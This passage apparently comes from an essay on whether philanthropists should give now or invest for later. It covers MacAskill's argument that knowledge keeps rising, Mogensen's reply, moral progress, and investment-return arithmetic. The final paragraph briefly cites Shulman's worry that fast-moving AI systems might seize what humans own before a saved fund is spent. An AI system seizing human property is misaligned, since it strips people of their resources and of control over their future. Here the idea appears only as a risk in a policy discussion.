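MacAskill's other main argument against the hypothesis is that influence has risen with knowledge and should keep rising. An educated European in 1600 knew nothing of most threats to human survival and believed witches could summon storms, so he would have done better to pass his money on to us. Mogensen replies that this comparison leaves out what people in 1600 could have achieved by investing. If the value of investing has risen as fast as the value of spending, the historical trend gives no reason to wait.

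Front-loading weakens MacAskill's argument in another way. He accepts that knowledge will eventually plateau, and that people might then want to spend much of what they have saved at especially important moments. If scientific knowledge levels off within a few centuries, there is much less to gain by waiting beyond that. But moral knowledge might not level off at the same time, since a larger energy supply doesn't obviously help people decide what is worth doing. MacAskill considers moral progress the most important reason we are better placed than people in 1600. If moral progress continued for thousands of years after the last important technology was developed, the best-informed choices would come well after the burst.

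Whether a donor today should save depends largely on whether the savings would survive until then. If investments earned one percentage point more than the economy's growth rate, a fund's share of world wealth would rise sevenfold in 200 years, and a donor who expected the decisive choices around 2230 should probably save. If they earned one point less, the share would fall by about the same factor. Shulman also worries that a fast-moving society of AI systems might seize what humans own before the fund was spent, leaving it worthless.
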